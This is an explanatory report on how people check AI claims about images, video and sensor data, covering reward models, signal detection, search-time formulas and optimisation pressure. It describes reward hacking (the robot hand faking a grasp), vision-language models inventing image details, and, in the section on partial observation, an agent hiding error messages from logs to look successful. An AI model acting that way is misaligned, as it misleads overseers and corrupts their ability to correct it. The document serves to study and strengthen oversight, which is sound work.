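# Overseeing AI claims about images, video and sensor data

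## Why claims about images, video and sensor records are costly to check

AI systems make many sensory claims, which are statements whose truth depends on what an image, video, scan or sensor record shows. Examples include claims that a chest X-ray shows no fracture, that a car's cameras recorded no pedestrian, or that a robot has picked up the cup in front of it. Checking a sensory claim properly takes inspection, which means examining the raw record and not a description of it. The overseer is the person or system whose verdict determines whether an output is accepted, rejected or used to train the model. Approving a false claim once lets one error through, but if developers then train on that approval, the model produces more claims like it.

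### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an experiment in which OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used human judgments instead of a hand-written score to train an AI system to grasp an object with a robot hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip that came closer to the goal, and the system learned from those choices. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only seemed to be grasping it.

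A single camera gives few cues for depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes, describes a case in which human raters saw a scene from only one viewpoint. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the raters to estimate depth.

This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal without doing the intended task better. The robot could have learned this without any notion of the rater. Presumably, some early movements put the hand between the camera and the object by chance, raters preferred those clips, and training made the movement more frequent. OpenAI published the case as an animation and a few sentences, with no count of how many of the raters' judgments were wrong, so it shows that the failure can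 happen but not how common it is.

Dharna and colleagues discuss the robot hand alongside cases in which a written score was flawed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets and outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race. A person watching would have spotted that at once. But the robot hand shows that human judgment is not always a remedy, because a person was watching it and had a flawed view.

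### How a verdict becomes a reward

A reward signal is the score or preference that training uses to make some outputs more likely and others less so. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built theirs from human verdicts in a loop:

1. The agent acts, at first randomly, and the software records its behaviour.
2. The software shows a person two clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better one, calls them equal, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
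3. A neural network learns to predict these choices. This is the reward model. It gives every moment of behaviour a score, and the scores in a clip add up to a total.
4. The agent trains to collect as high a predicted score as it can. Its new behaviour supplies new clips for step 2.

If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the reward model's predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

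$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The reward model is meant to save human time. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. To teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a person gave about 900 verdicts in under an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience. The reward model supplied the verdicts for everything the person did not watch, and it repeated the person's mistakes.

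Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming in their model a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. This accounts for slips, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not for cases like the robot hand, where everyone who looks through the same camera is likely to err in the same direction. More verdicts of that kind would only have reinforced the error in the reward model.

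### Why reading the claim is not enough

A machine can check some AI outputs from their text alone. A proof in a formal language contains every step, so a proof checker can go through it mechanically, and a program can be run against tests. Tests miss bugs, and a formal statement can fail to capture what its author meant, but these checks still settle a well-defined question. A claim such as "The hand is holding the object" can't be checked this way, because nothing in the text shows whether it is true.

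In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text) questions about images, in 20 categories, without attaching any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. They invented specific details such as licence plates, expiry dates and nodules in the brain. When asked to diagnose from missing medical images, Gemini-3-Pro tended to report disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote when given a real image.

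A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model examined the image. The same team trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions from that benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the way these models learn. In standard training, the best possible model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it. The gap is I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V carries about the answer A once the question Q is known. When the question nearly gives the answer away, this gap is close to zero, so training does little to produce visual grounding, meaning answers that depend on what the image shows. Training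 data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns how to handle them.

Their remedy was to add such examples, with declining as the correct response. Across ten base models, the share of blank or wrong images that drew an unsupported answer fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. This helps an overseer who sees only text, because a refusal is visible in text. However, across four training runs of one model, the trained versions wrongly declined 3.5 to 25 percent of valid images. Most of the remaining failures were on genuine images of the right kind but the wrong item, such as another patient's X-ray. These were hard for people too, with two human annotators disagreeing on 46 of 140 such responses, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

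Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind and low-vision people who regularly use AI image descriptions to flag unreliable statements about deliberately difficult images. With a single description, they flagged 0.53 statements per image. Their most common reason, in 13 of 24 cases, was a lack of detail, which is a poor cue because the inventions in *Mirage* were so detailed. When they instead got a digest of nine descriptions from three models that marked disagreements, they flagged 2.62 statements per image, and most of those flags were justified. Comparing descriptions is useful when nobody can look at the image, but it only reveals inconsistencies, so it misses errors that all the models share.

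### What limits inspection

Even when the overseer has the record, the most obvious limit is time. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare an average pair of clips. They needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, and for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team therefore used the shortest clips for which that proportion held. This may have hurt results in the video game Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level on human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Even at a few seconds each, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

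Long records make claims much harder to check, especially claims that something didn't happen. If an AI claims that a pedestrian crossed the road, it can cite the moment in the video for a reviewer to check. A claim that no pedestrian crossed during an hour's drive takes a second to read but about an hour to check.

An overseer can also look at a detail without noticing it, or notice it and misjudge it. Breast screening is a good place to study these errors because doctors go back to the earlier scan when a cancer is found later. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* separates misperception, where the radiologist does not notice the lesion, from misinterpretation, where the radiologist notices it but does not find it suspicious enough to call the patient back. Extra time might help with misperception, but it would help less with misinterpretation,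 which depends on knowledge and judgment.

Further checking doesn't help when the record never captured the evidence. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics* reports a review of 476 cancers that appeared between screening rounds in a UK population. Reviewers classed 59 percent as visible on the earlier mammogram and 41 percent as not visible. The non-visible cancers tended to appear later after screening, which is consistent with tumours that were tiny or absent on the day of the scan. The 59 percent figure needs careful interpretation, because only 24 of the 476 earlier scans had findings that the reviewers rated suspicious. Hindsight can also make a faint sign seem clearer than it was. In a similar Norwegian review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the radiologists knew the biopsy-confirmed location of each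 cancer, which no screening reader does.

The standard simulated robotics tasks penalise an agent for large torques, the twisting forces at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a supervisor cannot directly see torques in a video, though a sensor log would have contained them. The claims an overseer can check therefore depend partly on what someone decided to record beforehand. Theorists formalise this limit as a problem of partial observation.

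An overseer's performance also changes as a session goes on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists lapses of attention, poor interfaces and too little viewing time among the things that keep overseers from noticing relevant cues. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) discusses a laboratory task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on screen slightly longer than the rest. Their detection rate drops within three minutes. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and working out what causes it takes some measurement theory.

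### Measuring an overseer

Verdicts are scored against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth, such as a biopsy for a mammogram or the simulator's internal state for a simulated robot. A reference standard may contain errors. *STARD 2015*, a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, reserves the term "gold standard" for one without error (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015).

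Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the overseer finds, and specificity is the share of target-free cases that the overseer correctly clears. For someone checking an AI system's output, the target is a false claim. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that neither figure is a fixed property of a test. Both vary with the mix of cases and the choice of reference standard, so a sensitivity measured at one hospital or on one dataset may not hold for another.

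Signal detection theory explains why the two figures move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. In the theory, each case gives the observer some evidence that a target is present. Cases with a target give more evidence on average, but their range overlaps with that of cases without one. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Performance depends on how far apart the two ranges lie (d′, "d-prime") and where the criterion sits (c). Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", but here sensitivity always has its medical meaning, the share of targets found.

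With H for the share of targets that draw a "yes" and F for the share of non-targets that do, the formulas, as they appear in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. H is the sensitivity and F is one minus the specificity. A positive c means reluctance to say "yes".

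Take an invented overseer who checks 100 false claims and 100 true ones when fresh, and the same numbers again late in a session. The late results could come out in either of two ways:

| Overseer | False claims flagged (sensitivity) | True claims passed (specificity) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 84% | 84% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Late, more reluctant to flag | 69% | 93% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Late, less able to tell | 69% | 69% | 1.0 | 0.0 |

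Detection falls from 84 to 69 percent in both late rows, so which change took place can be identified only from the results on true claims. Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that the tasks in much vigilance research produce almost no false alarms to begin with, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

The difference between reluctance to flag and loss of discrimination matters for a reward signal because training depends on how much more often the overseer approves true claims than false ones. The fresh overseer approves 84 percent of true claims and 16 percent of false ones, a gap of 68 points. Reluctance to flag narrows the gap to 62 points, while loss of discrimination narrows it to 38.

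The criterion, c, and sensitivity, d′, also need different remedies. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that observers move their criterion when the payoffs for hits and false alarms change, so instructions or pay can shift c. Raising d′ takes a better record, a longer look or more skill. In the robot-hand experiment, stricter raters would have rejected real grasps along with fake ones, because the two looked alike on the screen. The white lines gave raters a way to tell them apart.

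## Theory: what imperfect inspection rewards

To discourage fake grasps, the raters in the robot-hand experiment only needed to catch enough of them that faking lost reward on average. How many is enough depends on how much reward a successful fake gains and how much a failed one loses.

### When inventing a detail pays

Suppose an AI system is describing a photograph and could add a detail for which it has no evidence, such as the number on a distant licence plate. If the overseer believes the detail, the system earns an extra reward b. If the overseer catches it, the system loses c. Leaving the detail out earns nothing and costs nothing. When the overseer catches a share d of invented details, the average reward for inventing one is

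$$(1-d)\,b - d\,c$$

This is positive, so inventing beats silence, whenever

$$d < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the penalty for a caught invention equals the gain from an uncaught one, the overseer must catch more than half of the invented details to make inventing a net loss. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the overseer must catch more than a tenth. With no penalty, inventing gives a net gain unless the overseer catches every invented detail.

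*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a reason to expect a positive b: human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their choices learn this preference. The paper also notes that most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", which amounts to setting c to zero.

Similar arithmetic applies to a model that is unsure of an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a one-point penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence, and a nine-point penalty only above 90 percent. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training methods that build such a penalty into the reward. Each penalty size fixes one trade-off between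 answering often and answering accurately.

Those schemes rely on a grader who recognises wrong answers. With a fallible grader, any answer that passes is rewarded, even if it is wrong. A made-up plate number is almost certainly wrong, but if the overseer catches only a third of them, it passes two times out of three.

Educated guesses are harder to deter than pure inventions because some of them are right, which leaves no error to catch. If a guess is right with probability p, deterring it requires (1 − p)d to exceed b/(b + c). If the gain b equals the penalty c and guesses are right 30 percent of the time, the overseer must catch 71 percent of the wrong ones.

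Too high a penalty trains the model to leave out true details as well as false ones, because overseers sometimes reject true details too. If the model gains b for an accepted detail and loses c for a rejected one, and overseers reject a share f of true details, reporting a true detail benefits the model on average only when f is below b/(b + c). The penalty must therefore keep b/(b + c) above f and below d, the share of false details that overseers catch. For an overseer who catches 84 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 16 percent of true ones, any penalty between about 0.2 and 5 times the gain works. If fatigue worsens those figures to 69 and 31 percent, the range shrinks to between about 0.45 and 2.2 times the gain.

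### How long the overseer has to look

A longer look catches more errors, and search theory has a formula for how many more. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide for people who plan rescues, derives it as follows:

1. A searcher follows a path of length L through an area A and spots anything inside a strip of width W.
2. Cut the path into n short pieces that lie independently of one another. Each piece sweeps an area of WL/n, so it misses the target with probability 1 − WL/(nA).
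3. The chance that all n pieces miss is this number raised to the power n, which approaches e^(−WL/A) as n grows.

At a steady speed V, the path length is V times the search time t. The chance of having found the target by then is

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{A}{WV}$$

The time scale τ is the time a searcher would need to sweep the whole area once with no overlap. A random search of that length has only a 63 percent chance of success, because it covers some places twice and others not at all. For someone checking an image, τ would be higher if the image were larger or if they took in less at each glance.

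*What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), which deals with soldiers looking for military targets, adds a ceiling to this curve, because people often fail to find a target even with unlimited time. Clutter lowers the ceiling and raises τ. For an overseer, the formula becomes

$$d = s\,\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where s is the share of errors that the overseer can see at all.

The exponential shape has some experimental support. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* (Lee, Man and Chan, 2019), 28 students looked for an X among 1,500 other letters through an on-screen magnifier. An exponential curve fitted the times of successful searches well (R² = 0.946). On that curve, detections begin only after about 53 seconds and then build up with a τ of about 180 seconds. The formula may therefore need an added start-up delay for demanding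 searches.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let the gain equal the cost, so that the threshold is 0.5, and let s = 0.8 and τ = 20 seconds. The overseer reaches the threshold when

$$0.8\,\left(1 - e^{-t/20}\right) = 0.5, \qquad t = 20 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.3} \approx 19.6 \text{ seconds}$$

A description with twenty claims therefore takes about 6.5 minutes to check. If fatigue raises τ to 30 seconds and the overseer still spends 19.6 seconds on each claim, the share caught falls to about 0.38 and each invention earns 0.23b on average. The table gives the time needed per claim for other values of s.

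| Share of errors visible (s) | Time per claim, τ = 20 s | Time per claim, τ = 30 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.9 s | 20.8 s |
| 0.8 | 19.6 s | 29.4 s |
| 0.6 | 35.8 s | 53.8 s |
| 0.51 | 78.6 s | 118.0 s |
| 0.5 or less | no time is enough | no time is enough |

The time needed rises slowly at first, then very steeply as s approaches the threshold. An overseer who can see just over half of the errors needs four times as long as one who can see 80 percent of them.

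The illustration assumes that every visible error is equally easy to find, that each claim must be inspected separately, that the overseer never rejects a true claim and that the search is memoryless. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (2025), on underwater robots, defines a memoryless search as one in which detections in different time intervals are independent. A methodical overseer would do better. The Coast Guard guide treats random search as the lower bound for organised search. A perfect sweep that never covers the same place twice would take the overseer only 12.5 seconds per claim. But the guide also suggests that the random formula may be a fair estimate for real searches, given how much goes wrong in them.

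τ is not constant either. *Search times and probability of detection in time-limited search* (2005) reports that searchers detect a target faster on average when they have a time limit, so a τ measured without a deadline may not apply to raters who have one. τ also varies between people. *What probability distribution describes search?* cites an experiment with 42 observers in which the fastest were 75 to 85 percent quicker than an average one, so two raters with the same time per claim could easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

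The rise in τ from 20 to 30 seconds is also an assumption, and only experiments can show how much fatigue slows people down. A modest margin would cover part of the rise. An overseer who spends 25 seconds on each claim stays above the threshold until τ exceeds about 25.5 seconds.

### Chance misses and repeated misses

The formula allows for misses where an overseer runs out of time before reaching a visible error, and misses where the overseer can't see the error at all. To tell these apart, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to look for a letter T among Ls and showed them every display twice. If misses are pure chance, the share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates. The share should be higher if certain targets are unfindable, because people would miss the same ones again.

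With white letters on a plain grey background, the misses were almost entirely chance. On a noisy background that roughly imitated the texture of a mammogram, faint targets produced more repeated misses. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ for the two showings and m₁₂ for targets missed both times, the share of unfindable targets is

$$u = \frac{m_{12} - m_1 m_2}{1 - m_1 - m_2 + m_{12}}$$

For example, if someone misses 20 percent of targets on each viewing and 10 percent on both, u is about 8.6 percent. Developers can estimate 1 − s for their own raters in this way by planting known errors and showing each rater the same errors twice.

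Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, made the letters harder to tell apart. People missed 22 percent of targets that stood alone and 31 percent of those in a cluster. The team estimated that about 20 percent of the misses for lone targets and 30 percent of those for clustered targets were the kind that repeat. The T in these displays is clearly a T once someone points it out, so the result doesn't carry over to details that are ambiguous even to a person looking straight at them.

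A second overseer helps much more when misses are due to chance than when overseers share a blind spot. Suppose each overseer catches half of the inventions. If their misses are unrelated, two overseers catch 75 percent between them and ten catch 99.9 percent. If they share a blind spot, as in the illustration with s = 0.8, two catch 69 percent, and adding more can never raise the total above 80 percent. The military search models assume unrelated misses, though *What probability distribution describes search?* acknowledges conflicting evidence on that point. A shared blind spot is more likely in the robot-hand experiment.

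### Spot checks and pairwise preferences

Checking every claim for 20 seconds may cost too much, so developers might inspect only a sample. If the overseer inspects a tenth of outputs and catches 80 percent of the inventions in them, the overall chance of catching an invention is 8 percent. For inventing to lose reward on average, the penalty must exceed

$$\frac{1 - 0.08}{0.08} = 11.5$$

times the gain. If fatigue lowers the 80 percent to 38, the penalty must exceed about 25 times the gain. If the overseer inspects only one output in a hundred, but catches 80 percent again, it must exceed 124 times.

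Large penalties can work in principle. Checking only a sample of claims reduces wrongful rejections in the same proportion as correct ones, so true details can still be worth reporting. But penalties are rare, which makes the training signal very noisy. If each invented detail has an 8 percent chance of being penalized, ten in a row will all go unpunished 43 percent of the time.

Whether a few careful inspections catch more than many quick ones depends partly on how long each inspection takes to set up. Suppose the budget allows an average of two seconds per output, with s and τ as before. Inspecting every output for two seconds catches 7.6 percent of inventions, while inspecting a tenth of outputs for 20 seconds each catches 5.1 percent, because the first seconds of a search are the most productive. But if opening the image and finding the right place takes two seconds, the quick inspections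 catch nothing and the careful ones still catch 4.7 percent.

Pairwise preferences, the kind of feedback that Christiano and colleagues used, fit badly with spot checks because they have no separate penalty to raise. Take two answers that are identical except that one contains an invented detail. Assume that the rater likes detail and so picks the longer answer unless the invention comes to light. The longer answer then wins a share 1 − d of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those choices puts it ahead by

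$$\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$$

This is positive whenever d is below 0.5, the same threshold as when c equals b. It makes no difference whether the invention is a wrong shirt colour or a tumour that isn't there, because the rater can only pick the other answer. When spot checks catch 8 percent of inventions, the answer with the invention wins by odds of 11.5 to 1, a lead of about 2.4 points.

Developers could discard all the pairs that nobody inspected. This would put the invented answer 1.4 points behind at d = 0.8 but leave far less data. They could also count each caught invention more than 11.5 times, or subtract an explicit penalty from the learned score. All three methods require a record of which pairs the rater checked against the image, which a preference alone does not include.

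### How optimisation amplifies an overlooked error

Developers often include a penalty in training for drifting away from the starting model. The size of the penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The model that best balances reward against this penalty gives each output x the probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

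where r(x) is its reward. A small β means strong optimisation, because the model can move a long way for a small gain in reward. It follows that a class of outputs, such as all descriptions containing an invented detail, grows when its average value of e^(r/β) exceeds the average over all outputs. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, who tested this formula on robots, explain that under weak optimisation it is enough to compare the ordinary average rewards, while under strong optimisation the highest-scoring outputs decide the result.

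Before training, a hypothetical model gives accurate, detailed descriptions 20 percent of the time, descriptions with an invented detail 10 percent of the time and vague descriptions 70 percent of the time. Accurate, detailed descriptions receive a reward of 1.0 and vague ones receive 0.2. The table shows the model's outputs after training, depending on how the overseer scores descriptions with an invented detail.

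| Reward for inventions | Class of output | Before | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Accurate | 20% | 49% | 94% |
| | Invented | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| | Vague | 70% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | Accurate | 20% | 43% | 42% |
| | Invented | 10% | 26% | 58% |
| | Vague | 70% | 30% | under 0.1% |

In the upper half, the overseer ranks accurate descriptions above invented ones. Weak optimisation still makes inventions more common, because both kinds of description replace vague answers. The share of accurate descriptions more than doubles at this stage, so someone who tracked only that share might conclude there was no problem. Stronger optimisation then removes most of the inventions. In the lower half, the overseer scores inventions slightly higher than accurate descriptions, perhaps because inventions sound more specific, and stronger optimisation makes them the majority.

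The formula also exposes a weakness in the threshold b/(b + c), which treats all inventions as equally likely to be caught. Suppose that b and c are both 1, that the overseer has unlimited time and that 80 percent of inventions are visible. An average invention loses 0.6 points. If misses are pure chance, every invention has that same expected reward, and at β = 0.5 inventions become 70 percent rarer relative to silence. But if the overseer always misses the same 20 percent, those inventions earn a full point each. The average of e^(r/β) over all inventions is then

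$$0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{2} \approx 1.59$$

compared with 1 for silence, so inventions become 59 percent more common relative to silence. About 93 percent of them are now of the invisible kind, and the overseer's catch rate has dropped from 80 percent to 7 without any change in the overseer. A catch rate measured before training can therefore be far too optimistic, especially if the model can produce the invisible errors separately from the visible ones.

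The formula describes the ideal end point of training. Luo and colleagues treat it as a first-order description of real fine-tuning, which can also create behaviour that the starting model did not show. They add that an output doesn't always compete with every other output. If a false statement can only replace a true statement about the same object, its reward has to be compared with the true statement's reward.

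### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about errors that the overseer cannot see. In their model, the AI system sees the full situation, while a person sees only an observation of it, such as a log or a camera image. When comparing two outcomes, the person infers what probably happened in each, estimates how good that would be on average, and is more likely to choose the one with the higher estimate. Standard training treats these choices as if the person had seen everything, so it learns how good each outcome looks (G_obs) instead of how good it is (G), as the developers intended.

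When G_obs is higher than G, the difference is the overestimation error. When it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures of a policy, meaning a system's way of acting, relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better to the person than the reference policy does and has a higher average overestimation error.
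- Overjustification means that the policy is actually worse than the reference policy and has a lower average underestimation error. The system gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an AI agent that installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. In an illustration with invented values, a successful installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error −1, a failure with a hidden error −3 and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time, so the agent averages 2.0 if it leaves errors visible and 1.0 if it hides them. But a person who sees no message about the installation thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and otherwise assumes that the agent never tried, so they value silence at −0.3. Hiding errors then appears to average 2.35,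 and training favours it. If the person put the chance of a hidden failure above one in three, training would favour leaving errors visible.

Suspicion can also lead training to reward unwanted evidence. In the paper's other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which produces a long log that the person would rather not read. Suppose a silent success is worth 5, a success with the long log 4, and a skipped installation 0. A person who thinks silence is as likely to mean "skipped" as "succeeded" values it at 2.5, so training favours the long log. An AI that attached a marked-up close-up to every trivial claim about an image would be doing much the same thing.

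The theorem compares a policy that appears optimal but is not with a truly optimal policy that does not appear optimal. Relative to the truly optimal policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's average apparent quality equals its average true quality plus its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The policy that looks best is actually worse, so it can only look better if its overestimation error is higher or its underestimation error is lower. Higher overestimation error in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation error in a policy that is actually worse is overjustification.

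The proof assumes that the same situation always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the person's choices follow the assumed formula. Lang and colleagues admit that the last assumption is unrealistic, but they consider it optimistic and expect real problems to be at least as bad. The person's beliefs must also be fixed without exact knowledge of the policy, because a perfect reasoner who knew the policy would judge it correctly on average, even without looking. The theorem gives the direction of the failure but not its size, so a policy that only slightly exaggerates its success also satisfies it.

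Training can sometimes repair the problem by taking the person's beliefs into account. Even then, some uncertainty about what the person values may remain. Lang and colleagues call this the ambiguity, and define it as the set of changes to the values of outcomes that would leave every choice the person makes the same. The logging example has no ambiguity, so the feedback determines the true values up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In the hidden-error example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the person thinks the two equally likely, their choices are consistent with a value of 5 for each, but also with 0 for success without suppression and 10 for success with it. A system that learned the second pair of values would keep hiding errors.

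In four tests with a simulated person, training that took the person's beliefs into account produced the best policy three times, while standard training never did. The theory explains the two successes in the logging example. It did not guarantee the third, in one of the two hidden-error tests, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

The repair would be much harder with real people, because someone would have to know what each rater believes on seeing each observation. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes about values. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex scene, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling raters' expectations about the features that matter. They also suggest mixing cheap judgments from partial observations with some expensive ones from full observations.

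### Quality per hour of human time

Some AI safety researchers see oversight mainly as a question of how well people can judge an AI system's actions in a limited time. A person with enough time could correctly judge nearly all of those actions, but there may be a huge number of them. Nobody will spend a whole project's budget on checking one action, so developers have to decide how much effort to put into each, which determines how subtle an error must be to go unnoticed. Good oversight methods produce more accurate verdicts for the same effort. The person only needs to know how good the given answer is, not what the best possible answer would be. On this view, developers may also do better by collecting far fewer verdicts than they do now and putting more effort into each, if larger models learn more from each one.

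In the search formula, this view concerns t and τ. Developers can pay for more time (t) or shorten the search (τ), for example through debate, in which AI systems argue over a claim and direct the judge to the relevant evidence. In the illustration, doubling the time from 19.6 to 39 seconds raises the share of inventions caught from 50 to 69 percent. Doubling it again raises the share to only 78 percent, because the ceiling is 80 percent.

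One objection to the quality-per-cost view is that no amount of inspection can reveal some details. If two situations produce exactly the same image, an inspector can't tell them apart from that image, however long they study it. Supporters of the view could answer that such details are rare, which is probably true for many tasks. But even if errors about these details are rare before training, strong optimisation will make them common if they earn full reward.

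Better tools can also move the boundary between the two positions. Li and colleagues found that a cue marking the location of every item in a display reduced the misses that people would otherwise have repeated. Those targets were on the screen all along but had been unfindable in practice, so better tools can raise s as well as lower τ.

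## Experiments on people inspecting images without AI advice

Psychologists and radiologists have measured what people miss in images since the 1940s. Their participants looked for letters, tools and tumours rather than false claims by an AI system, but they had the same basic task as an overseer. They had to decide whether an image contained something that mattered when most images did not.

### Watching for a signal

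During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more and more radar blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a hand moved round a dial in single steps and the observer had to report an occasional double jump. According to the National Academies Press review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

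The decrement is steeper when events come quickly. People also miss faint or brief signals more often, and their detection improves the longer a signal stays in view, up to about four seconds. Someone watching a robot's live camera feed is in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, because they can't look again at an event they missed. Checking still images at one's own pace is easier.

In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with detections, which points to a higher criterion (c) and an unchanged d′. People may be learning how rare the signals are. According to the review, d′ seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory. The shift in criterion is less certain than the decline in detections because false alarms are scarce, a problem Skinner and Giesbrecht raise.

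### Searching for rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner directly tested how the rarity of targets affects detection, using displays somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did, an increase known as the prevalence effect.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and nobody received feedback.

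| Displays with a target | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses. They had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent" and noticed the target just too late. Without the key, they also answered about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a successful detection.

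The experiment was small: each participant saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition, so the final 10 percent represents about 20 misses across the group. Searches took less than three seconds on average, and Fleck and Mitroff doubt that such slips explain many errors in radiology, where people typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. For raters who make a judgment every few seconds, though, a button that reopens the previous item would be an easy precaution.

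### Where a target gets lost

A searcher may never look at the target, may look at it without recognising it, or may recognise it and decide that it doesn't matter. An eye tracker shows whether the person looked, but not what they thought. A long look at an unreported target does suggest that they considered it.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students as they searched for a rare T or O among 24 letters. Under ordinary conditions, the students found 68 percent of the targets, never looked at 18 percent, and looked at the other 14 percent without reporting them. A student who recognised a T among Ls would have no reason to dismiss it, so those 14 percent were probably failures of recognition or slips of the hand.

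Medical images give people much more reason to dismiss what they notice, because many suspicious-looking marks are harmless. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that even after one radiologist has raised a concern, a consensus meeting can decide that the lesion is not suspicious enough to call the patient back.

### Why rarity increases misses

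The prevalence effect has two standard explanations. The first is that people give up sooner, because when almost no display contains a target, they learn that they can stop early and usually be right. Psychologists call the point at which a person stops the quitting threshold. The second is that people demand more evidence before they accept an item as a target. In the search formula, giving up sooner reduces the time t and demanding more evidence lowers the ceiling s, so extra time helps only with the first problem.

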